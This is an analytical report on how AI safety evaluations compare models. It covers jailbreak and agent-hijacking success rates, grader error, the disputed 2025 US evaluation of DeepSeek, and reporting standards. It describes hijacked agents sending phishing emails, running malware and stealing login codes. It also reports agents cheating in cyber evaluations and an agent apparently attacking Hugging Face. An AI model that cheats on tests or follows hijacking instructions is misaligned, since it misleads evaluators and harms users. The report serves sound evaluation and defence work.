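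*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in real tests. The researchers used 6,642 human labels of answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after they multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that were actually harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

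The title refers to their finding that four commonly used judges did little better than chance. The sample was difficult because the researchers left out everything the first judge had labelled harmless, including most plain refusals. Judges probably do much better on a normal mix of answers. But accuracy also varied between models and between attacks, so a judge's errors can distort a comparison even if it is accurate on average.

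### Compliance is not the same as usefulness

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give the attacker nothing useful. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier scoring methods rated jailbreaks as much more effective than human judges did. This was partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. Their method, StrongREJECT, first checks whether the model refused and then scores how specific and convincing the answer is. It still agreed well with human judges in the 2026 comparison of six methods.

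Under jailbreak, GLM-5.2's answers to malicious cyber requests tended to lose detail, which CAISI measured by the share of relevant keywords in each answer. Jailbreaks often made the model's biology answers less detailed too. An evaluator who counted only compliance would miss this loss of detail and overstate what an attacker gains from the jailbreak.

How much a model helps an attacker depends on both how often it complies and how useful its answers are. Suppose one model complies with 40% of harmful requests, and its answers contain on average 20% of what the attacker needs. Another complies with only 15%, but its answers contain on average 80%. The attacker then gets an average of 8% of the necessary information per request from the first model and 12% from the second, even though the first has the higher ASR. Comparing ASRs alone is especially risky when a strong hosted model rarely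 complies and a weaker open-weight model often does.

Detail is only a rough measure of usefulness, because an answer can be detailed and wrong. CAISI's biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. In cyber tests, evaluators can avoid this problem by setting tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether an exploit works. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon that way, so evaluators need experts to judge whether the answers are correct.

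## Testing the objections to a disputed report: the 2025 US evaluation of DeepSeek

The jailbreak rates of 94% and 8% come from a report that CAISI published on 30 September 2025. A congressman cited it to support a ban on DeepSeek, while Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called it a political hit piece disguised as science. The report's headline figures compare different sets of models, though both sides treated it as a single verdict on Chinese AI.

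### Which models are behind each headline

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release for the report, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 are hosted, while OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's service. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) describes all the models as running from local weights, which can't be true of the hosted ones.

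| Finding | DeepSeek model | American models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | V3.1 | The best US model | US model ahead on almost every benchmark |
| Cost | V3.1 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini 35% cheaper on average, over 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | "Frontier" models: GPT-5 and Opus 4 | DeepSeek agents 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 | "Reference" models | 94% of malicious requests answered, against 8% |
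| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models | "Reference" models | Four times as many repeated |

The release doesn't name the cheaper American model, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. The release also doesn't list the "reference" models behind the 8% figure. In the full report, CAISI defines the "frontier" models in the hijacking comparison as GPT-5 and Opus 4, so the 12-fold figure leaves out gpt-oss.

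CAISI used R1-0528 for both security comparisons because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, a choice that favors DeepSeek. But V3.1 was the most capable, and a company that picked it for that reason would not get R1-0528's security. The American model also changes between the headline comparisons, so anyone who combines them will picture a model with GPT-5's ability at GPT-5 mini's price, and no such model was available.

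### The scores, model by model

CAISI republished most of its capability scores in December 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
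| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

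GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests, by margins ranging from less than one point on MMLU-Pro to more than 33 on Cybench. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight, and led by almost 11 points on one of the mathematics tests. V3.1 also did better on six tests than gpt-oss, the only American model that was equally open, but gpt-oss did better on both hacking tests.

NIST reports that GPT-5 found three Cybench answers online, which slightly inflates its lead over DeepSeek V3.1. Even if GPT-5 had tried each of the 40 tasks only once, those answers could add at most 7.5 points to its score, far too little to account for the lead.

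The software-repair scores have a more serious problem. In the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek on MMLU-Pro and GPQA were close to those DeepSeek reported, but its SWE-bench scores were far lower. They blamed a weak scaffold and concluded that CAISI had understated DeepSeek's performance on one of the field's most important tests. But CAISI's SWE-bench scores tend to be low in general, and a weak scaffold probably lowered the American models' scores too, so V3.1's true score may be higher without being any closer to Opus 4's.

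### What gpt-oss shows about security

The open-weight baseline matters more for the security findings because a hosted model may have filters that a downloaded one lacks. CAISI's full report gives gpt-oss's results on both security tests, and the two have very different implications.

In the jailbreak test, CAISI used a well-known technique to request help with harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. DeepSeek's models helped with most of the requests. The frontier American models and gpt-oss each helped with at most half, which puts gpt-oss at least 44 percentage points below R1-0528. If CAISI ran gpt-oss the way it ran DeepSeek's models, from the weights with no filter added, a missing filter can't explain that gap.

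The true gap may be nearly as wide as the headline gap. Ticong gives ranges of 5% to 12% for the American models and 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's. If the first range includes gpt-oss, the gap is at least 82 points. But R1-0528's 94% falls just outside the second range, so the ranges may come from a different calculation.

In the hijacking test, CAISI found only that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of every DeepSeek model. This could mean that gpt-oss was much harder to hijack than R1-0528, or that it was no harder, in which case the whole 12-fold gap lies between the hosted frontier models and the open-weight ones. The results support a warning to companies choosing between R1-0528 and GPT-5, but they don't establish that DeepSeek does worse than other developers of open-weight models.

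Leaving gpt-oss out of the American average could have greatly changed the ratio. Suppose attackers hijack GPT-5 and Opus 4 in 3% of attempts each and R1-0528 in 36%, a ratio of 12. If they also hijack gpt-oss in 36% of attempts, including it raises the American average to 14% and lowers the ratio to 2.6. If they hijack gpt-oss in 12% of attempts, the ratio is 6.

Ratios like this are also unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero. In one hijacking task, according to Ticong, R1 agents tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%, a ratio of about 9. If the American rate had been 3%, the ratio would have been about 12. NIST's release gives the 12-fold ratio but not the underlying rates, which a reader needs when deciding whether to deploy an agent.

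### Hartford's objections

Hartford is not a neutral critic, because he makes models with their refusals removed, such as Dolphin. He discloses this at the top and bottom of his essay, and he labels his conclusions about CAISI's motives as opinion. Several of his objections are factual and can be checked against the report, whatever his interests are.

#### "They didn't compare to other open models"

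This is false as stated, because CAISI tested gpt-oss. Earlier in the essay, Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but doesn't say that CAISI had included it.

His remark about jailbreaks has some support. One method that He and colleagues re-ran succeeded on nearly every request to both gpt-oss models, although another succeeded much less often. CAISI's headline rates come from one common technique, and gpt-oss may have been better defended against that technique than against others.

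Hartford objects that the evaluation left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and argues that including them would have shown that open models in general have fewer safety layers. On jailbreaks, gpt-oss is a counterexample, but one model can't establish what is typical of open models, so a narrower version of the objection holds.

An earlier test supports him more. SecurityWeek reported that Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had run an automatic jailbreaking algorithm against six models, using 50 harmful prompts. All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded, as did 96% of those on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 86% of those on GPT-4o, a hosted American model. The rate for OpenAI's o1 was 26%. The difference between R1 and Llama is only two prompts. If CAISI had included Llama, its readers would have been less likely to conclude that weak refusals are specific to Chinese models.

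#### App, API and local use "blurred together"

Hartford distinguishes three ways of using DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's own app and API send prompts to servers in China, running the weights at home sends nothing to anyone, and with a third-party host, privacy depends on the host. He accuses NIST of deliberately conflating the three.

The security tests don't mix DeepSeek's hosted service with its open weights, since CAISI ran the weights itself. NIST's release also doesn't allege any backdoor or spyware in the weights. Hartford spends most of the essay rebutting that claim, which he attributes to panic online.

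He is wrong, though, to treat local use as a cure for the problems that CAISI did find. He invites readers to run the model with a network monitor and see that it sends no data. That test is enough for a model that only answers questions, but an agent has tools that can send email and open web pages. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. An agent running on a company's own machine can do the same if it has the same tools.

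The objection is stronger when applied to the conclusions people drew from the report. In its release, NIST warns of risks to developers, consumers and national security but does not say which risks come from which way of using the model. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the report would build support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The most obvious reason to keep DeepSeek's app off an official's phone is that the app sends data to China, which CAISI's tests of self-hosted weights did not measure.

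#### "Secret benchmarks"

CAISI did use private tests, built with universities and other federal agencies, and outsiders can't fully check those results. But Hartford goes too far in calling the report unverifiable, because the largest capability gap in the table is on Cybench, which is public.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) lists other public tests in the report, including SWE-bench Verified, the mathematics contests and AgentDojo, the framework for the hijacking tests. Lambert and Brand compared several of CAISI's scores with DeepSeek's own. Ticong reports that the jailbreak prompts were also public. Private tests also have an advantage, since developers can't train their models on them.

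The objection is strongest for the political questions. CAISI wrote its own test of Chinese Communist Party narratives because no standard one existed. Hartford adds that nobody tested the American models for American bias, and NIST's release reports no such test. He is also right that a model repeating official Chinese views isn't a security vulnerability in the sense that hijacking is.

The headline fourfold ratio also depends on the language. Ticong reports that in one dataset, V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In English, the ratio is therefore closer to two than to four.

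#### No older American models

Hartford asks how easily people could have jailbroken GPT-3 in 2020. CAISI didn't test GPT-3 or any other early American model, so he is right about the facts. The omission doesn't weaken the advice to buyers, because a company choosing a model in September 2025 had no reason to consider GPT-3.

The report supports only limited conclusions about causes. Hartford thinks DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak because the company spent less on safety training. That is plausible, and Cisco's result for GPT-4o suggests that American developers had similar trouble not long before. But DeepSeek might have cared less about refusals, or found it harder to train models to refuse. CAISI measured how often the models complied, and those rates are consistent with all three explanations.

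Developers other than DeepSeek can at least reduce the weakness. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a modified version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If that is right, a company can use R1 without accepting the refusal rate CAISI measured, though criminals can still download the original.

#### "No methodology provided" for costs

Hartford describes CAISI's cost finding as a claim that DeepSeek's models cost more per token, but CAISI's claim was about the cost of reaching similar results. V3.1 had lower list prices, according to Ticong, but GPT-5 mini was cheaper once CAISI counted retries, tool calls and the work needed to finish each task.

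According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the report also explains why CAISI chose GPT-5 mini and acknowledges limits to the comparison, so the objection fails. A better objection is that CAISI used a single American model, and a buyer can't learn anything from its result about the cost of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

Part of the gap may also come from how DeepSeek's models were hosted. Ticong attributes some of V3.1's extra cost to a 64,000-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and slower responses. Both depend partly on the host's hardware and settings. With a longer window, V3.1 might have needed fewer passes through the same material and so cost less per task.

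### "American AI dominates"

The best evidence for Hartford's remaining charge, that the report had a political purpose, is the press release. It quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk quotes CAISI's statements that the results are preliminary, that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and that including a model does not "assert their superiority over any other model". The last statement reads like a standard notice against endorsing products, so it doesn't withdraw the finding that GPT-5 scored higher, but it is hard to reconcile with a minister's announcement of American dominance.

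"Dominates" fairly describes GPT-5's lead over V3.1 on the hacking tests, but not its lead of less than a point on MMLU-Pro. Nor does the word fit Opus 4, which scored below V3.1 on both mathematics tests, or gpt-oss, which scored below it on six of eight tests.

Lutnick's remark about foreign AI goes further beyond the evidence. The only foreign models CAISI tested were three from one Chinese company, DeepSeek. In a separate post on X, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Lutnick also warned against letting adversaries "control AI". DeepSeek had no control over the copies CAISI tested, because CAISI ran them itself.

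Some of the overstatement is in NIST's own text. Under a heading stating that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", NIST compares one DeepSeek model with one American model. In the release, NIST also lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, but reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Whether DeepSeek lagged in adoption depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight baseline, presumably gpt-oss, received in its first month. But CAISI's figures for Kimi K2 Thinking imply that people downloaded gpt-oss at least twice as often as R1 in the month after each release.

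Lambert and Brand also questioned CAISI's chart of total downloads. OpenAI leads that chart largely because the count includes GPT-2, a model from 2019. Their own count, which excludes models released before ChatGPT and filters out suspicious spikes in downloads, produces very different totals.

News reports stretched the findings further. NIST had written that the best US model beat V3.1 on "almost every benchmark", which Tom's Hardware changed to "all tests". NIST also wrote that the best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks, which MeriTalk reported as a general 20% deficit. NIST's own sentence is easy to misread because the percentage is relative. On SWE-bench, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, but their scores differ by only 12 percentage points.

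MeriTalk also reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable US model. If GPT-5 mini costs 35% less than V3.1, a job that costs $100 with V3.1 costs $65 with GPT-5 mini. V3.1 therefore costs 54% more, so this error favours DeepSeek by understating the price difference.

Supporters of the report generalised too. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios the report confirmed that Chinese models "are easier to subvert", and compared them to "Huawei on steroids". The report supports the claim about subversion only for R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, against the attacks CAISI used. DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week, and Tom's Hardware noted that this might make some results out of date.

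Later tests have produced less uniform rankings. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time on DeepSeek's V3.2 but 45.3% of the time on a variant of it, V3.2-Speciale. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attacks on the way agents use resources, with the same agent software and tools for every model. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84.1% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither study repeats CAISI's tests, so they don't refute its 2025 figures, but they are a reason not to apply those figures to every Chinese model or every kind of attack.

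### Do later findings answer the charge of bias?

The evaluation's political purpose is documented. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST's description of the centre's duties refers to "adversary AI systems". It is unclear whether that purpose affected the measurements, the choice of comparisons or only the publicity.

There is little sign that it affected the measurements. DeepSeek's own scores on the knowledge tests were close to CAISI's, and Cisco had found R1 at least as easy to jailbreak as CAISI did. An evaluator willing to distort results to favor American companies would have had little reason to publish the instances in which GPT-5 looked up answers.

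The choice of comparisons is more open to criticism, and CAISI has since changed some of its practices. When it evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 2026, it published its rule for choosing the American model for comparison and fixed its benchmarks in advance. V4 Pro was cheaper than the American model on most of the tests compared, the opposite of the 2025 report's headline finding on cost. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, published by NIST, CAISI described the model as potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

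The publicity has also become calmer. NIST's write-ups of Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro do not quote ministers. In an early 2026 article on agent hijacking, NIST described DeepSeek's models as "more vulnerable than leading U.S. models", which is a better summary of the hijacking result than Lutnick's.

The V4 Pro finding is much stronger evidence against bias than the GLM-5.2 finding, because it put a Chinese model ahead of an American one on a measure where CAISI had earlier reported the reverse. The GLM-5.2 finding ranks that model only against other Chinese models, so an evaluator biased towards American companies could easily have published it.

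Neither finding can show that the 2025 report was right, because CAISI tested different models under partly different rules. The findings also don't answer a subtler form of the charge. CAISI is mandated to look for weaknesses in Chinese models, and its published evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM use American models mainly as baselines. Even if every score is accurate, readers will learn more about the faults of the Chinese models than the faults of the American ones.

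## Reporting so that a sceptic can check: disclosure, independence and replication

Much of the argument over the 2025 DeepSeek report concerned facts that CAISI could have put on the first page, such as which American models the 8% jailbreak rate was based on. Disclosure can let a hostile reader repeat part of the test, or see where another reasonable choice would have changed the result, even if it won't make that reader trust the evaluator.

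### A checklist, tried on one report

Evaluators should report nine things, roughly in the order they decide them. The last column applies the list to CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the more detailed public comparisons.

| What to report | Why | What CAISI published on V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question and threat model | They determine which settings are fair | The question (how far V4 Pro trails the frontier), but no attacker |
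| 2. Exact model version and test date | Developers can change hosted models without notice | Model names, reasoning levels and the month |
| 3. Access mode | Hosts can add filters or compress the weights | Self-hosted for V4 Pro; nothing on the American models |
| 4. Safeguards on or off | A blocked answer can look like a wrong one | Nothing |
| 5. Reference models and the rule that chose them | Another rival could reverse the finding | A rule for the cost comparison only |
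| 6. Attempts and budgets | Extra tries and tokens raise most scores | Token limits for the agent tests, but no number of attempts |
| 7. Scoring rule and grader error | Graders can make different mistakes on different models | The scoring rule, but no error rates |
| 8. Uncertainty | A small gap may be due to chance | Margins for the overall scores, but not for single tests |
| 9. Claims the results don't support | Readers will otherwise make those claims themselves | Caveats on a few tests |

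The missing safeguard settings are the most serious gap, because the tests include hacking puzzles, which a hosted model's filters may block. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the puzzles, so filters can't have stopped it often. Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and readers can't tell whether refusals lowered that score. CAISI did report these settings for each group of tests two months later, in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

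A sceptic would also have trouble recalculating the eight-month lag. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to compare the American and Chinese frontiers over time, but it published scores for only nine benchmarks, so the results of at least seven are missing. CAISI plans to publish a longer account of its method, but a file with every model's result on every task would be more useful, since anyone could then try a different weighting.

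The ninth item takes only a sentence or two. For Alder and Birch, the invented models with identical refusal training, an evaluator might write: "On 3 March, Birch gave harmful answers to 40 of 100 jailbreaks when self-hosted without a filter, and Alder gave 10 through its public API. We did not test Alder without its classifier, so these results do not show which model has better refusal training." A journalist could still leave out the second sentence, but a critic couldn't accuse the evaluator of hiding this limitation.

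### What the published standards cover

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft contains voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Other governments began to build on it while it was still a draft, and international guidance published in July still cited the January version.

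According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), CAISI advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. CAISI also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers wanted CAISI to go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent often gets different results on the same task.

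Repeated runs matter in security tests because attackers can retry. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of attack tasks in a single run. One always fails the same 30%, while the other has a 70% chance of success on each try at any task. With three tries per task, an attacker would still complete 70% of the tasks using the first agent, but about 97% using the second. A report of a single run would show no difference between them.

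The July guidance comes from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members finished their first guidance document to coincide with a meeting in Seoul.

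*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) separates scoring from prompts and settings. Evaluators should always score models with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may keep another from performing at its best. For capability tests, this largely settles the dispute over whether to treat models identically or tailor the treatment to each.

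Using the same grader for every model isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that an AI judge can be equally accurate on two models and still put their attack success rates 14 points apart. NAAIMES recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. A comparison therefore needs a separate sample for each model.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to name the company that served the model and give any known details of how it was served. Evaluators should also say whether safeguards were on, justify that choice, and describe any attempts to get round them. They should keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, and record the version of the test code.

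These rules would fix several of the problems in earlier comparisons, but the members' guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capability. It excludes safeguard testing, agent testing and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover rankings of models by how easily people can jailbreak or hijack them. According to AISI, the members plan to work on agents' capabilities next, so guidance on comparing safeguards may take longer.

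McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests in the documents that accompany new models. They ask developers to describe the version tested, the safeguards in place, the elicitation and the baselines. That would make two companies' reports easier to compare, but STREAM is mainly about describing one model's tests, and it doesn't cover hacking or agent hijacking.

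The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, sets minimum terms for independence, access and transparency when outsiders test a developer's model. These terms matter most for hosted models, because the developer can refuse access or attach conditions to it. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so the developer has no comparable influence over what testers publish.

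### Committing to the tests in advance

An evaluator who chooses benchmarks after seeing the scores can change which model appears to lead. In CAISI's results on nine benchmarks, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 4.8 percentage points. V4 Pro leads by an average of 2.5 points on the four benchmarks most favourable to it and trails by 13 on the four least favourable.

CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand and did not select them based on results. If so, this rules out the most obvious kind of cherry-picking. But readers have to take CAISI's word for it, because the statement appeared alongside the results and CAISI doesn't cite an earlier, dated plan in its write-up.

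An evaluator who commits only to the benchmarks can still decide afterwards how to weight the subjects, which rival to use in the cost comparison and which failed runs to leave out. CAISI left two benchmarks out of its cost comparison and gave a plausible reason for each, but a plan published in advance would have shown which exclusions it expected and which it decided on later.

NAAIMES describes a stricter practice, preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before working on the model. The draft can contain empty tables that show which comparisons the final version must include. Medical researchers use similar plans to stop themselves from reporting only the outcomes that favour a drug.

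Preregistration is harder when a new model appears without warning and officials want an answer within days. Evaluators can prepare by publishing a standing plan for every new model, with fixed tests, scoring weights and rules for choosing comparison models, and then listing any departures from it. Another advantage of a standing plan is that a government body would have to treat domestic and foreign models the same way or explain the difference.

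Evaluators can commit to a private test without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. A reviewer who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that the tasks are the original ones. But the hash doesn't prove that the evaluator ran only that test. Someone could prepare five tests, publish a hash for each and report only the most convenient result, so the evaluation plan also has to state how many tests there are.

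Setting some tasks aside for the final result stops evaluators from adjusting prompts until a model does well on the tasks they will report. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests saving 20% to 30% of the tasks for the reported score and using the rest for tuning. This split works badly for small security tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the score. If a model solved 5 of 10 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 24% to 76%. With so few tasks, evaluators would do better to tune the prompts on a different test and keep all 41 for the result.

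### Private tests and how outsiders can check them

Private tests stop developers from training on the questions, but outsiders can't tell whether the tasks were fair or the grading was right. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn to do well on widely distributed ones. Scale kept its chemistry test, DualChem, private so that no model would have seen the questions.

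Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to assess a private result. Tom's Hardware reports that on one of Anthropic's internal tests of exploit-building, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3's figure came from 100 randomly selected tasks. If each model tried the same tasks once, GLM-5.3's lead over K3 is only four successes. If two models were equally able, all four successes would go to one of them about one time in eight. K3 also scored well below GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3 is probably the better exploit-builder, but the private test adds little to the evidence outsiders can examine.

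#### Sample tasks and held-out data

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to publish part of a test and keep the rest private as a control. If a model scores 85% on the public questions and 65% on equally difficult private ones, it was probably trained on the public questions or similar ones. The institute adds that evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the test, because developers can generate new training material from the published part.

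Publishing a small sample of the tasks is still useful to a sceptic, particularly if it comes with results for each task. Suppose an evaluator has 300 private tasks, reports that a model solved half of them, and publishes 60. An outsider who reruns the 60 and finds that the model solved 40% has learned little, since the 10-point gap is within the margin of error for 60 tasks, which is about 13 points. If the evaluator also lists which of the 60 the model solved, the outsider can find the tasks where the two results disagree and look for the cause.

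Evaluators must choose the sample at random. A hand-picked set of clear, well-graded examples would make a bad test look good.

#### Reruns by someone else

Evaluators can also give the whole test to an outsider who agrees to keep it secret. NIST has started to offer such a service. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, researchers can submit a dataset and find out how leading models perform on it, while developers can submit models for testing on data they never see. The programme initially covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help with disputes over hacking or jailbreaks.

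Software can reduce the need for trust on both sides. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes PySyft, a tool that lets researchers analyse sensitive data without seeing or copying it. An outside statistician could use such a tool to recalculate a confidence interval from CAISI's private results. This would catch arithmetic errors, but the statistician would still have to trust that CAISI's tasks were sensible.

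Who reruns the evaluation also affects whether people trust the result. ISED suggests that evaluators share sensitive findings with trusted parties such as members of the international network. China isn't a member, so DeepSeek or Z.ai might not accept a rerun by the network as neutral. A rerun in Singapore or Kenya would still persuade more people than one by another American agency.

Open-weight models are easier to retest, because an evaluator can publish the tasks a year after the test and anyone can run them on exactly the same weights. The published tasks can't have leaked into a model that already existed. By then, the developer of a hosted model may have changed or withdrawn it, in which case no one else could repeat the test. Evaluators can make later checks easier by recording a hash of the weights they used.

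#### Transcripts

Transcripts let readers see how a model reached an answer, which matters because agents cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A reader who has only the scores can't tell an exploit that worked as intended from one that took a shortcut. The Princeton researchers used transcripts to study customer-service agents and found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Princeton University says accuracy scores alone would have hidden this pattern.

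In security tests, the transcript of a successful run may contain working instructions for an attack. ISED therefore recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. The public might get the task list, the number of runs and the reasons for each failure, while a trusted reviewer reads a random sample of complete transcripts and publishes an opinion on them. Failed and refused runs are often safe to release in full, and a sceptic most needs them to check whether the tester gave a model a fair chance.

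### Testers with something to gain

ISED also asks evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer, and nearly everyone with the money and skill to compare leading models has a potential conflict to disclose.

#### Governments

CAISI has interests beyond measurement. The duties NIST lists for the renamed centre include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed "Rapid-fire Evaluation of PRC Frontier Models" as a separate line of CAISI's testing work.

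The centre also has closer relations with American developers. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations under such arrangements, some on still-unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. This access improves its capability tests of American models. But American companies can learn about a weakness privately and fix it before release, while Chinese companies may read about theirs in a public report.

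AISI has similar ties. Its blog lists collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it relies on developers to switch off classifiers for its cyber tests. An institute that published an unfair or careless report on one of those companies could lose access. We see no sign that these ties have changed AISI's results, but readers should know about them.

#### Anthropic and GLM-5.3

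Anthropic had more to gain from its report on GLM-5.3 than a government would. Fasano and colleagues contrast the model's weak safeguards with Claude's and present its arrival as the outcome Anthropic had expected when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. A finding that open weights are dangerous therefore supports both Anthropic's product and its release policy. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, though, that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

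Critics concentrated on these motives. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing and had released two new Claude models within days of alarms about the pace of AI development, although its chief executive had called for pacing the frontier. It also found the altered copy of GLM-5.3 unsurprising, since people regularly post open-weight models with their refusals removed. That is a fair point about novelty, but it doesn't affect the more useful findings about what the alteration cost and how much of its ability the model kept.

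Others had already accused closed-model companies of this kind of self-interest. In July, *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) argued that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work now aims to stoke fear and win favourable regulation, and that proprietary developers were increasing their lobbying against open-weight competitors. Its main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which apparently came from an agent OpenAI was testing and which hosted models had refused to help analyse. The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular measurement of GLM-5.3 is wrong.

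Readers can better account for Anthropic's interest by separating the claims that others have confirmed from those that depend on Anthropic alone. Others have confirmed GLM-5.3's cyber ability. CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Z.ai itself had warned in August about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, as Axios reported. Z.ai had a commercial reason to advertise that ability, but no reason to help Anthropic's case against open weights.

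Outsiders need Anthropic's help to check the claim that the attacks failed on Claude, which is the claim that helps Anthropic's sales most. They could repeat the misleading-prompt test on the public version of Claude, but they would need the exact prompts, the Claude version and the scoring rule. Publishing the prompts would help attackers, so Anthropic could instead give the prompts to AISI or another outside tester. Only Anthropic can supply a Claude model with its classifiers off.

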